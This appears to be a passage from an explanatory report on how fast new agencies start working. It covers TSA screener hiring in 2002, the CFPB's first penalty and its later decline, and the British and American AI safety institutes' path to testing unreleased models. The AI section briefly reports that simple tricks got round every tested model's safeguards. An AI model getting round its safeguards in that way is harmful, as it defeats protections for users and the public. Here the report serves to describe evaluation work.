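About one applicant in 13 passed the tests. Only 15 percent of the old workforce, the private firms' screeners, passed them.

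Lockheed Martin, a defence company, ran the training. NCS Pearson typically finished making job offers in a city on a Friday, and Lockheed started teaching there the following Tuesday. Its 1,000 temporary instructors gave recruits 44 hours of classroom lessons. Recruits then spent about 65 hours at a checkpoint, supervised by a mobile team of trainers. The first 300 members of this team had gone to Oklahoma City for training in late March, and the team eventually grew to about 3,000. The team started at Baltimore/Washington International Airport and moved from one airport to the next as local screeners took over.

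Contractors also investigated applicants' backgrounds, scheduled shifts and fitted uniforms. Some recruits did not meet a TSA employee until they were on the job, according to Government Executive's *Screening the Screeners* (2003).

### How many people did the TSA hire?

Hiring totals range from 44,000 to 65,000, mostly because sources count different groups. Government Executive's *Transportation agency hires 44,000 screeners; union aims for them* reported the lowest figure, from the government's announcement on 18 November 2002 that it had met the deadline. Two others come from DHS inspector general reports, *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004) and the 2005 audit of the hiring contract.

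| Total | Whom it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 44,000 | Passenger screeners hired by 18 November 2002 | Government Executive |
| 55,600 | Passenger and baggage screeners hired by December 2002 | DHS Office of Inspector General, 2004 |
| 56,267 | Passenger and baggage screeners hired by 31 December 2002 | DHS Office of Inspector General, 2005 |
| 61,292 | People who accepted a screening job | Government Executive |
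| About 65,000 | The whole agency at the end of 2002, including air marshals | Dillingham, 2003 |

The gap of about 5,000 between accepted offers and screeners probably consists mostly of people who never started, failed the training or left early. Other differences are harder to explain. *Aviation Security* (Berrick, 2004), another GAO testimony, dates the total of more than 55,000 to 19 November 2002, but the TSA's head, James Loy, had said the day before that the agency still needed to hire more baggage screeners. The total is probably the year-end figure, attached to the better-known date. The TSA's own offices and contractors also kept conflicting counts, so the best estimate is about 56,000 screeners, give or take perhaps a few thousand.

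### Why the hiring contract cost seven times its estimate

NCS Pearson's contract had an initial ceiling of $104 million. Early press accounts put the final cost at $700 million. The TSA settled the contract in December 2004 for $741 million, $144 million less than the company had billed.

Within a month of signing, the TSA told NCS Pearson to set up temporary test centres within two hours' drive of each airport instead of relying on its existing ones. The company eventually opened about 150 and billed $435 million for them. One was in a resort hotel in Telluride, Colorado, where hiring cost almost $40,000 per screener. It was chosen after a travel firm had looked at 13 hotels in four towns, most of which could not offer the rooms for long enough or install fast data lines in time.

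Accounts later differed on who had wanted the temporary centres. DHS officials said that they had made the change together with NCS Pearson, after the company failed to attract enough candidates to its own centres for the Baltimore airport. But The Vindicator's *Contract to hire screeners adds $343 million, but why?* reported that documents and interviews showed the government had imposed the change well before the Baltimore hiring. The inspector general's audit supported the company on this point and also found that the TSA had not analysed what the change would cost.

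Most of the increase seems to have come from the number of people tested rather than from the hotels. NCS Pearson had expected to test 35,000 people to find 30,000 screeners. It tested 328,000, because the TSA nearly doubled the number of screeners it wanted, added a large reserve list and set tests that most candidates failed. The original price works out at about $3,000 per person tested, and the final one at about $2,300. The comparison is rough, since a large programme should cost less per person than a small one, but it suggests that the main error was signing a contract before knowing how many people to hire or how many would pass.

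The deadline caused much of that error, and it also weakened control over spending. When the TSA signed the contract, its only contracting officer was also responsible for many other large contracts. By April the TSA knew that the cost could reach $542 million. Its managers told NCS Pearson to keep working without approved funds and to do whatever it took to meet the deadline. The contracting officer did not formally approve the changes until September. Federal contract auditors later found $298 million of expenses without adequate documentation. Lee Kair, then the TSA's head of purchasing, denied that the agency had mismanaged the contract and said that "the contract environment was fluid" (Government Executive, *Management flaws cited for cost hikes on screener hiring contract*, 2006).

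Fraud seems to have played a small part at most. NCS Pearson agreed in 2008 to pay $5.6 million over allegations that it had overcharged for subcontractors' labour, according to Washington Technology's *NCS Pearson to refund government for TSA overcharges* (2008). The payment was less than 1 percent of the contract.

Haste may not be the whole explanation. In 2016, long after the emergency, the TSA signed another recruitment contract, worth up to $290 million. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA Needs to Improve Its Oversight for Human Capital Contracts* (2021) found that the TSA had not managed the contract in a fiscally responsible way, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

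### Screeners at work before their checks were complete

The TSA planned four background checks on each screener. Recruits were supposed to pass two quick checks before training. One compared their fingerprints with FBI criminal records, and the other searched commercial databases, credit records and terrorist watchlists. The two slower checks, which covered past jobs, education and references, could continue after recruits had started work.

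The plan for background checks was stricter than the old rules for private screeners, but the TSA had too few people to review each result and decide whether the screener was suitable. In a sample of files examined by the DHS Office of Inspector General, about two-thirds of screeners had started work before anyone ruled on their fingerprint results. In February 2003, TSA staff collected more than 500 boxes of paperwork from NCS Pearson, whose contract had ended, and unexpectedly found original forms for more than 20,000 screeners. The company had never sent these forms to the federal personnel office, so thousands of checks had not begun.

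At the end of May 2003, six months after the deadline, more than half of the TSA's 53,505 screeners still had at least one background check outstanding. Loy told Congress that the agency had dismissed 1,208 screeners by early June, mostly for felony convictions, according to Government Executive's *TSA chief says screener background checks complete by fall*. That was about 2 percent of the people it had hired. The TSA was also slow to remove people who failed. At one airport, 12 of 13 disqualified screeners kept their badges for 89 to 255 days after the TSA rejected them.

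The TSA also dismissed some screeners by mistake. Between about March and July 2003, 309 screeners challenged their dismissals, and the agency reinstated 129 of them. Some had been victims of mistaken identity. The TSA usually gave screeners no chance to answer the evidence before dismissing them, which saved time at first but led to more appeals.

After a congressional subcommittee set a deadline of 1 October 2003, the TSA added staff and contractors and largely cleared the backlog. The workforce was officially complete in November 2002 but took almost another year to pass the checks the TSA had designed.

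### Did the new screeners find more weapons?

Nobody has published a good comparison of screening before and after the TSA took over. In TSA tests at 32 of the largest airports in 2002, private screeners missed almost a quarter of fake guns, dynamite and bombs. The TSA began covert tests of passenger screening in September 2002 and had carried out 1,095 by January 2004. Berrick reported that these tests had exposed weaknesses, but gave no failure rate. For the first year the agency had little other evidence. The FAA had used software that inserted images of weapons into X-ray scans and recorded whether screeners noticed them, but the government switched it off after the September 11 attacks for fear of causing delays and panic. The TSA began turning it back on only in October 2003.

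In April 2004 the DHS inspector general, Clark Kent Ervin, told a House subcommittee that federal and private screeners had performed "equally poorly", as The Washington Times (2004) reported. The private screeners worked at five airports in a trial set up by the Act, where companies hired them to the same standards as the TSA's own. GAO also found that the two groups performed similarly, but warned that the tests were not representative of airports in general. The comparison is relevant to whether screeners should work for the government, but it does not show whether either group was better than the screeners of 2001.

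Required classroom training rose from 12 hours to 40 and annual turnover fell to an average of 14 percent, both indirect signs of improvement. But an internal study in July 2003 found many weaknesses in the screeners' performance and attributed them to poor skills, low motivation, a bad working environment and the wrong incentives. The TSA had trained recruits to start work before it had programmes to maintain their skills or train their supervisors. GAO found that it had still not fully developed either programme by September 2003.

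The TSA had also hired too many screeners at some airports and too few at others, and in 2003 it set out to cut 6,000. By early 2004 several large airports were short of staff. Their managers complained that headquarters controlled all hiring and took months to open a test centre after they asked for people. The agency had set up its fast hiring operation for one campaign and did not keep up that speed afterwards.

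### The luggage machines took longer

The TSA planned to install about 1,100 large scanners, which X-ray bags, and 6,000 smaller devices, which detect traces of explosives on a swab. In June 2002 it had 200 of each in use, at 56 airports. The agency could add trainers and test centres by spending more money and working longer hours, but it depended on manufacturers for the scanners, and many airports needed building work before they could use them. Dillingham doubted that manufacturers could supply enough machines by the end of the year.

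In November 2002, with the deadline a few weeks away, Congress allowed the TSA to give airports up to another year. The agency reported that machines were checking about 90 percent of hold luggage on 31 December. Staff searched the rest by hand or with dogs, or confirmed that each bag's owner was on the plane. In February 2004 every airport had equipment, but the TSA still could not screen all bags with it because some machines were broken and some airports lacked enough machines or the people to run them.

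Uncertainty about equipment also slowed the hiring. An airport with large scanners needed fewer screeners than one that relied on swabs and hand searches, so the TSA could not be sure how many people an airport needed until it knew which machines would be used there. This was one reason NCS Pearson had to wait until June for its schedule.

### Why screeners were easier to hire than specialists

The TSA showed that a government can recruit, test and train more than 50,000 people in about six months once it has prepared the process. It did so in unusually favorable conditions, because Congress had suspended the normal hiring rules and the country had just suffered a terrorist attack. The job required only a high school diploma or equivalent experience, and 1.7 million people applied, so the agency could reject most of them and still fill its posts. Recruits needed about a week in a classroom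 and less than two weeks of supervised practice. An agency that needs a few dozen people with rare technical skills can't rely on a large pool of applicants or a short course.

The TSA had trouble finding enough of its own specialists. Its purchasing office had grown to only 13 people by June 2002, which the inspector general considered too few for the contracts they had to manage. The office had 73 by January 2005, more than two years after the hiring campaign ended. The TSA also had too few staff to judge background checks. Contractors could supply thousands of trainers and interviewers, but the TSA needed experienced officials of its own to decide what to buy, check the work and rule on difficult cases.

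The TSA is also a regulator that enforces security rules on airlines and airports. It took over that role from the FAA three months after the law passed and inherited rules already in force. Its year of hiring is therefore weak evidence about how quickly a new agency could start enforcing. The TSA could put screeners at checkpoints after a short course because they only had to follow a procedure that others had already written.

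## Why did the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau take two years to reach its first penalty?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) polices mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance in the United States. President Obama signed the law that created it, the Dodd-Frank Act, on 21 July 2010, and the bureau announced its first penalty almost exactly two years later. It spent the first year preparing, as Congress had intended. For the next five and a half months it had no director, so it could not use most of its new powers. It announced the penalty six and a half months after a director arrived. Since February 2025 the bureau has also been the best recent example of a working regulator quickly ceasing to function.

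The main dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Overview of Actions Taken by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a briefing for Congress from August 2012:

| Date | Event | Months since the law |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2010 | Obama signs the Dodd-Frank Act | 0 |
| 21 July 2011 | The bureau opens and takes over powers from seven agencies | 12 |
| 4 January 2012 | Obama installs Richard Cordray as director | 17½ |
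| 18 July 2012 | First public enforcement action, against the bank Capital One | 24 |

### Why Congress allowed a year of preparation

Before 2010, seven federal agencies shared responsibility for consumer finance law. Five of them supervised banks, savings associations or credit unions. The housing department handled some of the mortgage laws, and the Federal Trade Commission wrote rules under others. The EPA had received whole programmes with their staff, but the CFPB was to receive parts of agencies whose work was mostly in other areas and would continue.

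The Dodd-Frank Act required the Treasury Secretary to set a single date for existing agencies to transfer powers to the CFPB. The date had to be between 6 and 12 months after the law was enacted, though the secretary could extend the limit to 18 months. The agencies kept their powers until then, so existing consumer protections did not lapse. Timothy Geithner, then the secretary, chose 12 months, for reasons he gave in the CFPB's *Designated Transfer Date* (2010). The bureau needed time to hire people and to plan how to combine five agencies' examiners, who inspect banks' records and practices to see whether they follow the law. It also had to set up a national centre for consumer complaints and begin merging two overlapping mortgage forms.

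The bureau inherited its work on banks, but its biggest job was supervising lenders and other financial firms that are not banks. No federal agency had ever supervised payday lenders, mortgage companies, debt collectors or credit reporting companies, so the bureau had to build this part of its work from scratch.

Treasury officials had started preparing before the law passed. In May 2010 they commissioned a study of earlier federal mergers and start-ups, and in July they drew up a plan. Elizabeth Warren, a Harvard law professor who had proposed such an agency in 2007, led the work from September 2010 as a special adviser.

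### What was ready when the bureau opened

The inspectors general of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, who audit those institutions from within, examined the bureau's preparations between April and July 2011. They published their *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011) six days before the bureau opened.

| What the bureau needed | Progress by June or early July 2011 |
|---|---|
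| Senior managers | 4 of 6 associate directors and 19 of 35 assistant directors hired |
| Staff from other agencies | 349 offers made, 172 accepted |
| Examination handbook | Nearly finished |
| Database for supervising banks | Borrowed from the Office of Thrift Supervision until the bureau could build its own |
| Accounting and basic IT | Provided by the Treasury |
| Pay | Its own scale, comparable to the Federal Reserve's |
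| Information about firms | Sharing agreements with all seven agencies and with regulators in more than 30 states |

The bureau saved a lot of work by borrowing from other agencies. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings associations and was about to close under the law that created the bureau, had a database that already did roughly what the new examiners needed. The Treasury could run the bureau's accounts on its existing systems. Accessibility Standards Canada also borrowed staff in its first weeks, but it had no funding of its own for its first few months, whereas the bureau had asked the Federal Reserve for more than $135 million before it opened.

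The bureau had more trouble getting staff than systems. By 30 June, three weeks before it opened, only half of the employees who had received transfer offers had accepted, and officials were waiting to hear from others. The law allowed 90 days after the opening to complete the transfers. The bureau was least complete in its division for supervision and enforcement. Officials said they were meeting their hiring targets but expected to keep recruiting after the opening, especially for that division, and none of the four associate directors in place was responsible for it.

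The inspectors general judged the bureau's plans appropriate and said success would depend on carrying them out. They relied mostly on the bureau's own documents and interviews with its officials, and they finished before anyone could see whether the plans worked. Staffing figures from the following summer are a better test. The bureau had planned to have more than 1,200 employees by the end of 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had 889 on 30 June, so it needed to add more than 300 in six months to meet its target.

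### The powers that needed a director

The bureau opened without a director. The Dodd-Frank Act had provided for this by letting the Treasury Secretary run the bureau until the Senate confirmed one, but the secretary could use only some of its powers. The inspectors general set out the difference. Under the secretary, the bureau could:

- write rules and issue orders under the consumer laws it had taken over
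- examine banks, savings associations and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets
- enforce orders that the old agencies had already made against those institutions
- take the old agencies' place in lawsuits about the work it had inherited

The Bureau generally could not use its new powers to prohibit unfair, deceptive or abusive practices or to require clearer descriptions of financial products. It also could not supervise non-banks under the new law, so payday lenders and debt collectors still had no federal examiner a year after Congress had voted to give them one.

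The post was empty for political reasons. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators wrote to Obama that they would block any nominee until a board replaced the bureau's single director and Congress controlled its budget. That July the House passed a bill to put a five-person commission in charge. The 44 senators had enough votes to block a nominee because ending a filibuster then took 60 of the Senate's 100 votes.

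Obama contributed to the delay too. He did not announce a nominee until 18 July 2011, three days before the bureau opened and almost a year after he signed the law. He passed over Warren, whom Republicans strongly opposed, and chose Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio who was already running the bureau's enforcement team. An earlier nomination would have met the same opposition, but part of the fight would have taken place during the preparatory year instead of the bureau's first months of work.

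Cordray's nomination fell short in December with 53 votes. On 4 January 2012 Obama appointed him using the president's constitutional power to fill posts temporarily while the Senate is in recess. The bureau immediately launched its programme for supervising non-banks, using the same examination manual as for banks. It could move quickly because staff had spent the previous year gathering data on these firms and had asked the public which other industries the programme should cover.

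### Did the missing director delay the first penalty?

The bureau's examiners found that call centres working for Capital One had pressured or misled customers who rang to activate their credit cards. The call centres sold them extras such as credit monitoring and payment protection, which is supposed to cover card payments if the customer falls ill or loses a job. The bureau ordered the bank to refund about $140 million to 2 million customers and pay a $25 million penalty. Capital One settled, so no court tested the penalty.

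The bureau could examine large banks, including Capital One, from the day it opened, and a bank has no legal right to turn examiners away. The bureau's first compulsory act was therefore probably an examination within weeks of opening, about a year after the law passed, although nobody seems to have recorded the date.

However, the bureau charged Capital One with deception, and it could not use its new power over deceptive practices until Cordray became director in January 2012. Its staff could collect evidence from July 2011. If the case had been ready when he was appointed, the penalty should have followed soon after. It took another six and a half months, which suggests that the investigation and settlement determined the timing and that the vacancy delayed the penalty little.

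The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had supervised national banks since the Civil War, fined Capital One $35 million on the same day as the CFPB and over the same products. The OCC had a full staff and had long been able to punish deception by banks, yet it was no faster. This also suggests that the CFPB's newness did not cause the delay, but the evidence is suggestive at best, because the OCC may have held back so that the two agencies could announce their actions together.

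The lack of a director hampered the supervision of non-banks more, delaying its start by five and a half months. The bureau had no predecessor in supervising these firms, so no older agency could do the work in the meantime.

The EPA won a court order against Armco Steel about 14 months after Nixon sent Congress his plan for the agency. The CFPB took ten months longer to reach its first penalty. Most of the difference comes from the time before each agency opened, which was five months for the EPA and a year for the CFPB. Once open, the EPA took nine and a half months and the CFPB took twelve. The comparison is loose, since the EPA took Armco to court and the CFPB settled, but it gives little reason to think the CFPB was slow at enforcement itself.

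### Did secure funding and deadlines make it quick?

The CFPB had two advantages that many new agencies lack. The Federal Reserve funds it, so it does not have to ask Congress for a budget each year. Congress also set deadlines for many of its early rules. Either could explain why the bureau issued so many rules in its first few years.

A lack of money did not delay the bureau. The law let it draw roughly $550 million in the 2012 financial year, and it planned to spend $329 million. By the end of June, nine months into the year, it had spent $247 million, almost exactly the planned rate. Hostile members of the House could pass a bill to put the bureau under the normal budget process, but they could not cut its funding while the bill was stalled in the Senate.

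The effect of deadlines is easier to test, because the Dodd-Frank Act set them for some rules but not others. The dates below are when the bureau announced its final rules.

| Rule | Deadline for the final rule | Final rule issued | Time since the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and errors in money transfers abroad | 21 January 2012 | 20 January 2012 | 18 months |
| Checks that a borrower can repay a mortgage | 21 January 2013 | 10 January 2013 | 2½ years |
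| A single set of mortgage disclosure forms | None (a proposal was due by 21 July 2012) | 20 November 2013 | 3 years 4 months |
| Data on lending to small businesses | None | 30 March 2023 | 12 years 8 months |
| Customers' access to their own financial data | None | 22 October 2024 | 14 years 3 months |

Protected funding did not by itself make the bureau quick. The bureau had that funding throughout and finished the rules with firm deadlines on time, but two of the rules without firm deadlines took more than a decade. Five rules are too few for a useful average, and the slow ones also faced changes of leadership and strong opposition from lenders.

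The deadline for the mortgage rule was also unusually effective. If the bureau had missed it, the Act's broad requirement would have taken effect without a rule to explain it, and lenders would have had to guess what counted as a reasonable check on a borrower's income. Lenders therefore had a reason to want the rule finished. Factories had no such reason when Congress gave the EPA a year to write its industrial discharge limits, because a late rule let them wait.

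The bureau also had help with the two fastest rules. The Federal Reserve had proposed versions of both in spring 2011, before it handed over the work. The CFPB reopened the mortgage proposal for public comment in May 2012 and finished the rule eight months later. The EPA had likewise inherited reviews of the evidence on air pollution.

The small-business rule got a deadline only after community organisations in California sued the bureau in 2019 for failing to write it. The settlement in 2020 put the remaining steps under a court's supervision. Almost half a century earlier, an environmental group had used a lawsuit to get the EPA to act on its discharge limits.

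Firms also did not have to follow a new rule as soon as it was issued. Lenders had until January 2014 to comply with the mortgage repayment rule and until October 2015, more than five years after the Dodd-Frank Act became law, to start using the new disclosure forms.

### Ten years of arguments about whether it was lawful

The recess appointment that gave the bureau its powers turned out to be legally weak. On the day he appointed Cordray, Obama also appointed three members of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that those three appointments were invalid because the Senate's break had lasted only three days. The case did not involve the CFPB, but the same reasoning applied to Cordray's appointment.

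By then the bureau had repaired most of the damage. The Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013, after Democrats threatened to change its voting rules. Six weeks later he ratified, or formally approved again, everything he had done under the earlier appointment. A federal appeals court accepted the ratification in 2016, in the bureau's case against a California lawyer named Chance Gordon. The bureau had sued him in July 2012 over a scheme that charged struggling homeowners for help with their mortgages.

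For its first year and a half under a director, the bureau relied on an appointment by Obama that was almost certainly invalid. Both the Capital One penalty and the mortgage repayment rule date from that period. Firms could have used the 2014 ruling to challenge both if a later political deal had not ended the Senate's refusal to confirm a director.

The next challenge concerned the director's job security. The Dodd-Frank Act gave the director a five-year term and let the president dismiss the director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2017 the bureau sent a compulsory demand for documents to Seila Law, a California law firm that offered to help people with debts. The firm refused, arguing that the Constitution did not allow Congress to protect a single director from dismissal in this way. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in June 2020. It removed the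 protection but left the rest of the bureau intact.

An appeals court decided that December that the demand to Seila Law was still valid, because a director whom the president could dismiss at will had since ratified it. It had taken almost four years to settle whether one firm had to hand over documents. Most firms did not fight that hard, and the bureau kept bringing cases throughout. But the episode shows why the date of an agency's first compulsory act is a poor guide to how it will fare against a firm with good lawyers and a constitutional argument.

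Trade associations for payday lenders then challenged the bureau's funding, hoping to overturn a 2017 rule that limited how often a lender could try to take money from a borrower's bank account. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022 that Congress had to approve the bureau's spending more directly. The Supreme Court reversed that decision seven to two in May 2024. Clarence Thomas, one of its most conservative members, wrote that a law naming the source of the money and its purpose was enough. Nearly fourteen years after its founding, the bureau had established that it could lawfully exist in roughly its original form, but lenders still did not have to comply with the 2017 rule.

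### How quickly the bureau stopped enforcing

The bureau had about 1,700 employees when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump dismissed its director, Rohit Chopra, on 1 February, which the 2020 ruling allowed him to do without giving a reason. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, took over as acting director a week later and within days told staff to stop almost all work.

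On 27 February, less than a month after Chopra's dismissal, the bureau dropped a lawsuit accusing Capital One of depriving savers of more than $2 billion in interest. It had filed the case six weeks earlier. It was much larger than the case that led to the bureau's first penalty, which was also against Capital One and took the bureau two years to impose.

Cutting the staff took longer because the courts intervened. The administration tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of employees, and a federal judge temporarily barred mass terminations in March 2025. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) reported that the government submitted a smaller plan a year later. On 19 June 2026 the appeals court refused to let the government start those cuts and sent the case back to the judge. Berry's *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026) reported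 that in July the judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its union to delay layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director.

Reuters reported that the smaller plan would cut the workforce by about two-thirds, while Bloomberg Law's *Trump Taps Capital One's Brian Johnson to Lead Hobbled CFPB* (2026) reported that it would cut about half of the remaining staff, after hundreds of departures. Both can be right if Reuters was counting from the start of 2025. In that case, a rough estimate from rounded figures is that the bureau still had about 1,100 employees in June 2026 and the plan would leave about 570. If these figures are close, the bureau had already lost about a third of its staff without any mass layoff, and the plan would make it smaller than it was in June 2012, a year after it opened.

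In May 2026 the bureau said it would move all its staff to its Washington headquarters, which Reuters expected to drive more people to resign. A court can block a mass dismissal more easily than it can stop people from leaving when their employer makes the job unattractive.

The injunction also did more to protect jobs than the bureau's work. The bureau had "largely been inoperable" since Trump's return, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026), and much of what it did was undo its earlier actions. It still had most of its employees and nearly all of its legal powers, but it no longer intended to use those powers, so lenders had lost most of their reason to fear it.

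Vought saw this as a correction. He told Congress in July 2026 that he had found the agency "weaponized", according to the law firm Orrick's summary of the hearings, *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026). An administration that thinks a regulator has gone too far can stop most of its enforcement within weeks, without changing the law.

### Money that depends on the director

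The bureau's funding was designed to protect it from political pressure, mainly from Congress. But the Federal Reserve pays only what the bureau's director requests, and in February 2025 acting director Russell Vought told it that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That November, government lawyers argued that the bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits. The Federal Reserve had been losing money, so there were none.

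*Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that a judge found this attempt unlawful and unconstitutional in late September 2026, after two other judges had made similar rulings. But Congress had already lowered the bureau's funding cap in July 2025, from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, a base that the law adjusts for inflation. Funding outside the annual budget is therefore harder for Congress to cut than ordinary funding, because Congress has to pass a new law, but such funding offers little protection against a director who does not want the money.

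The vacancy that began in 2025 also differed from the one in 2011. In 2011 the bureau's staff wanted to use its new powers but couldn't without a director. In 2025 and 2026 acting directors had the full powers of the post under the ordinary law on temporary appointments. In November 2025 Trump nominated Stuart Levenbach, a budget official, for the permanent job, which allowed Vought to stay as acting director for another 210 days (Berry, 2026, *Trump picks Brian Johnson, former CFPB No. 2, to lead bureau*). Vought's time ran out on 1 August 2026, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, took over (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*).

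Trump's next nominee, Brian Johnson, was an executive at Capital One and had been the bureau's deputy director during Trump's first term. He told senators in July that he would keep an "open mind" about staffing, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB nominee Johnson pledges to restore accountability at agency* (2026). A Senate committee backed him 13 to 11 on 17 September, as Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reported, and the administration said it had paused the layoffs so that Johnson could decide whether to go ahead with them.

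A director could restart some enforcement quickly, because the powers are still in the law, the examination manuals exist, and the remaining lawyers could file cases. Replacing several hundred experienced people would take much longer. In 2011 the bureau could make offers to trained examiners at other agencies, which were required by law to take part in the transfer. It would not have that source of staff a second time.

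## How quickly did the AI safety institutes become able to test advanced models?

Britain's AI safety institute was testing unreleased models about nine months after the government announced its forerunner, and the American institute took just under a year. The CFPB needed about a year to start examining banks, which had to let its examiners in. AI companies, by contrast, can choose whether to let an institute test their models, and neither institute can order a developer to change a model or fine one that refuses a test.

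### Britain's first thirteen months

On 24 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on the large AI models behind such chatbots. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. That month the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised early or priority access to their models. All three are *frontier developers*, companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. The taskforce was a team inside a government department, so ministers could create it without an act of Parliament.

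On 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit on AI safety, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). AISI reported on 5 February 2024 that it had taken on 23 researchers since October, hired leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford University, and begun testing models before their release. It published its first results on 20 May 2024, when it had more than 30 technical staff.

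Those results covered five models. Several could answer expert-level chemistry and biology questions, and several could solve cyber security exercises written for secondary-school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. AISI found that basic tricks could get round every model's safeguards. It did not name the models, so readers could not tell which company's product had which weakness. A regulator usually has to be more open about which companies it is criticising.

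AISI's speed should be measured from the April decision to create the taskforce, because the institute continued the taskforce's work with the same people. By the November summit, the taskforce had already spent six months hiring researchers and talking to developers. Counting from the summit makes AISI look even faster, since it was testing unreleased models three months later.

### Staff and money in Britain

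AISI then grew steadily, and by August 2025 it had about 250 staff, some 90 of them technical. In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, DSIT, the department that runs the institute, said AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The technical team had roughly tripled in just under two years. Most of the other employees work on policy, operations and strategy.

The institute also attracted senior people from industry and the security services. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to AISI, Adam Beaumont, its interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete was running the institute by September 2026.

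The first £100 million was a starting fund, not a yearly budget, so it's hard to compare with later figures. In November 2026 an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the American institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government called its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body.

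In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute, which didn't require a new law. The institute would focus on crime and national security and no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The change doesn't seem to have interrupted its testing, since it published research on model safeguards both before and after.

### A slower start in Washington

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the British summit. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Commerce Department. The institute got its first director, a White House economic adviser, in February 2024. Its initial budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

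In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models together and to share research, access and staff. The American institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August, ten months after the institute was announced. These gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its first published test of an unreleased model, carried out with AISI, came out on 19 November and covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

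| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Government announces the body | 24 April 2023 | 1 November 2023 |
| Leader named | June 2023 | February 2024 |
| Testing of unreleased models under way | By 5 February 2024 | By October 2024 |
| First published results | 20 May 2024 | 19 November 2024 |
| Time from announcement to published results | 13 months | 12½ months |
| Power to compel a developer | None | None |

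The two institutes took almost the same time to publish results, although the American one had far less money. The American institute probably benefited from starting second, because AISI had already developed tests and released its testing software, and the first American results came from a joint project with AISI.

The American institute then changed more than the British one. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025), a Harvard researcher, saw a change of emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". The centre remained responsible for testing models for risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. It also became industry's main contact in the government and began checking foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses.

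In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, that provided for testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its agreements with its two earlier partners to fit its new instructions. CAISI had therefore taken two and a half years to reach agreements with all five companies. One of them, Google DeepMind, had promised the British taskforce access in June 2023.

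### The American centre in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement had resigned after a few months.

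IFP, a Washington think tank, put the centre's operating budget at $15 million and called this too little for the work the administration had given it. This differs from the Associated Press figure of $10 million, perhaps because the two cover different years or were calculated differently. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, said the centre probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He was sponsoring a bill to give the centre the legal basis it still lacked.

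The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In November, the latest assessment listed on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* was of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. Anyone can download that model, so the centre did not need the developer's permission to test it. The public could not see anything the centre had since learned about unreleased American models.

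Control of the centre was also moving towards the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both reports rely on unnamed people, but they describe the same shift. Critics feared that politicians would soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that the centre would gain influence and money.

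### Japan and France

Japan founded its AI safety institute in February 2024, inside an existing government agency for information technology. Much of the institute's early work was writing guides on how to test AI systems, which didn't require access to unreleased models. France set up its institute in January 2025 as a network of existing bodies, without creating a new legal entity. One member was Inria, the national computer science institute, which had been working with AISI since February 2024.

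Both countries could open an institute quickly because they built on older organisations, much as the United States did with the EPA. The institutes inherited general expertise in computing and security, but no team that had tested frontier models. The smaller institutes can gain some experience of such testing through joint exercises. In July 2025, for example, AISI reported on an international exercise to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

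### How can an institute test a model without legal powers?

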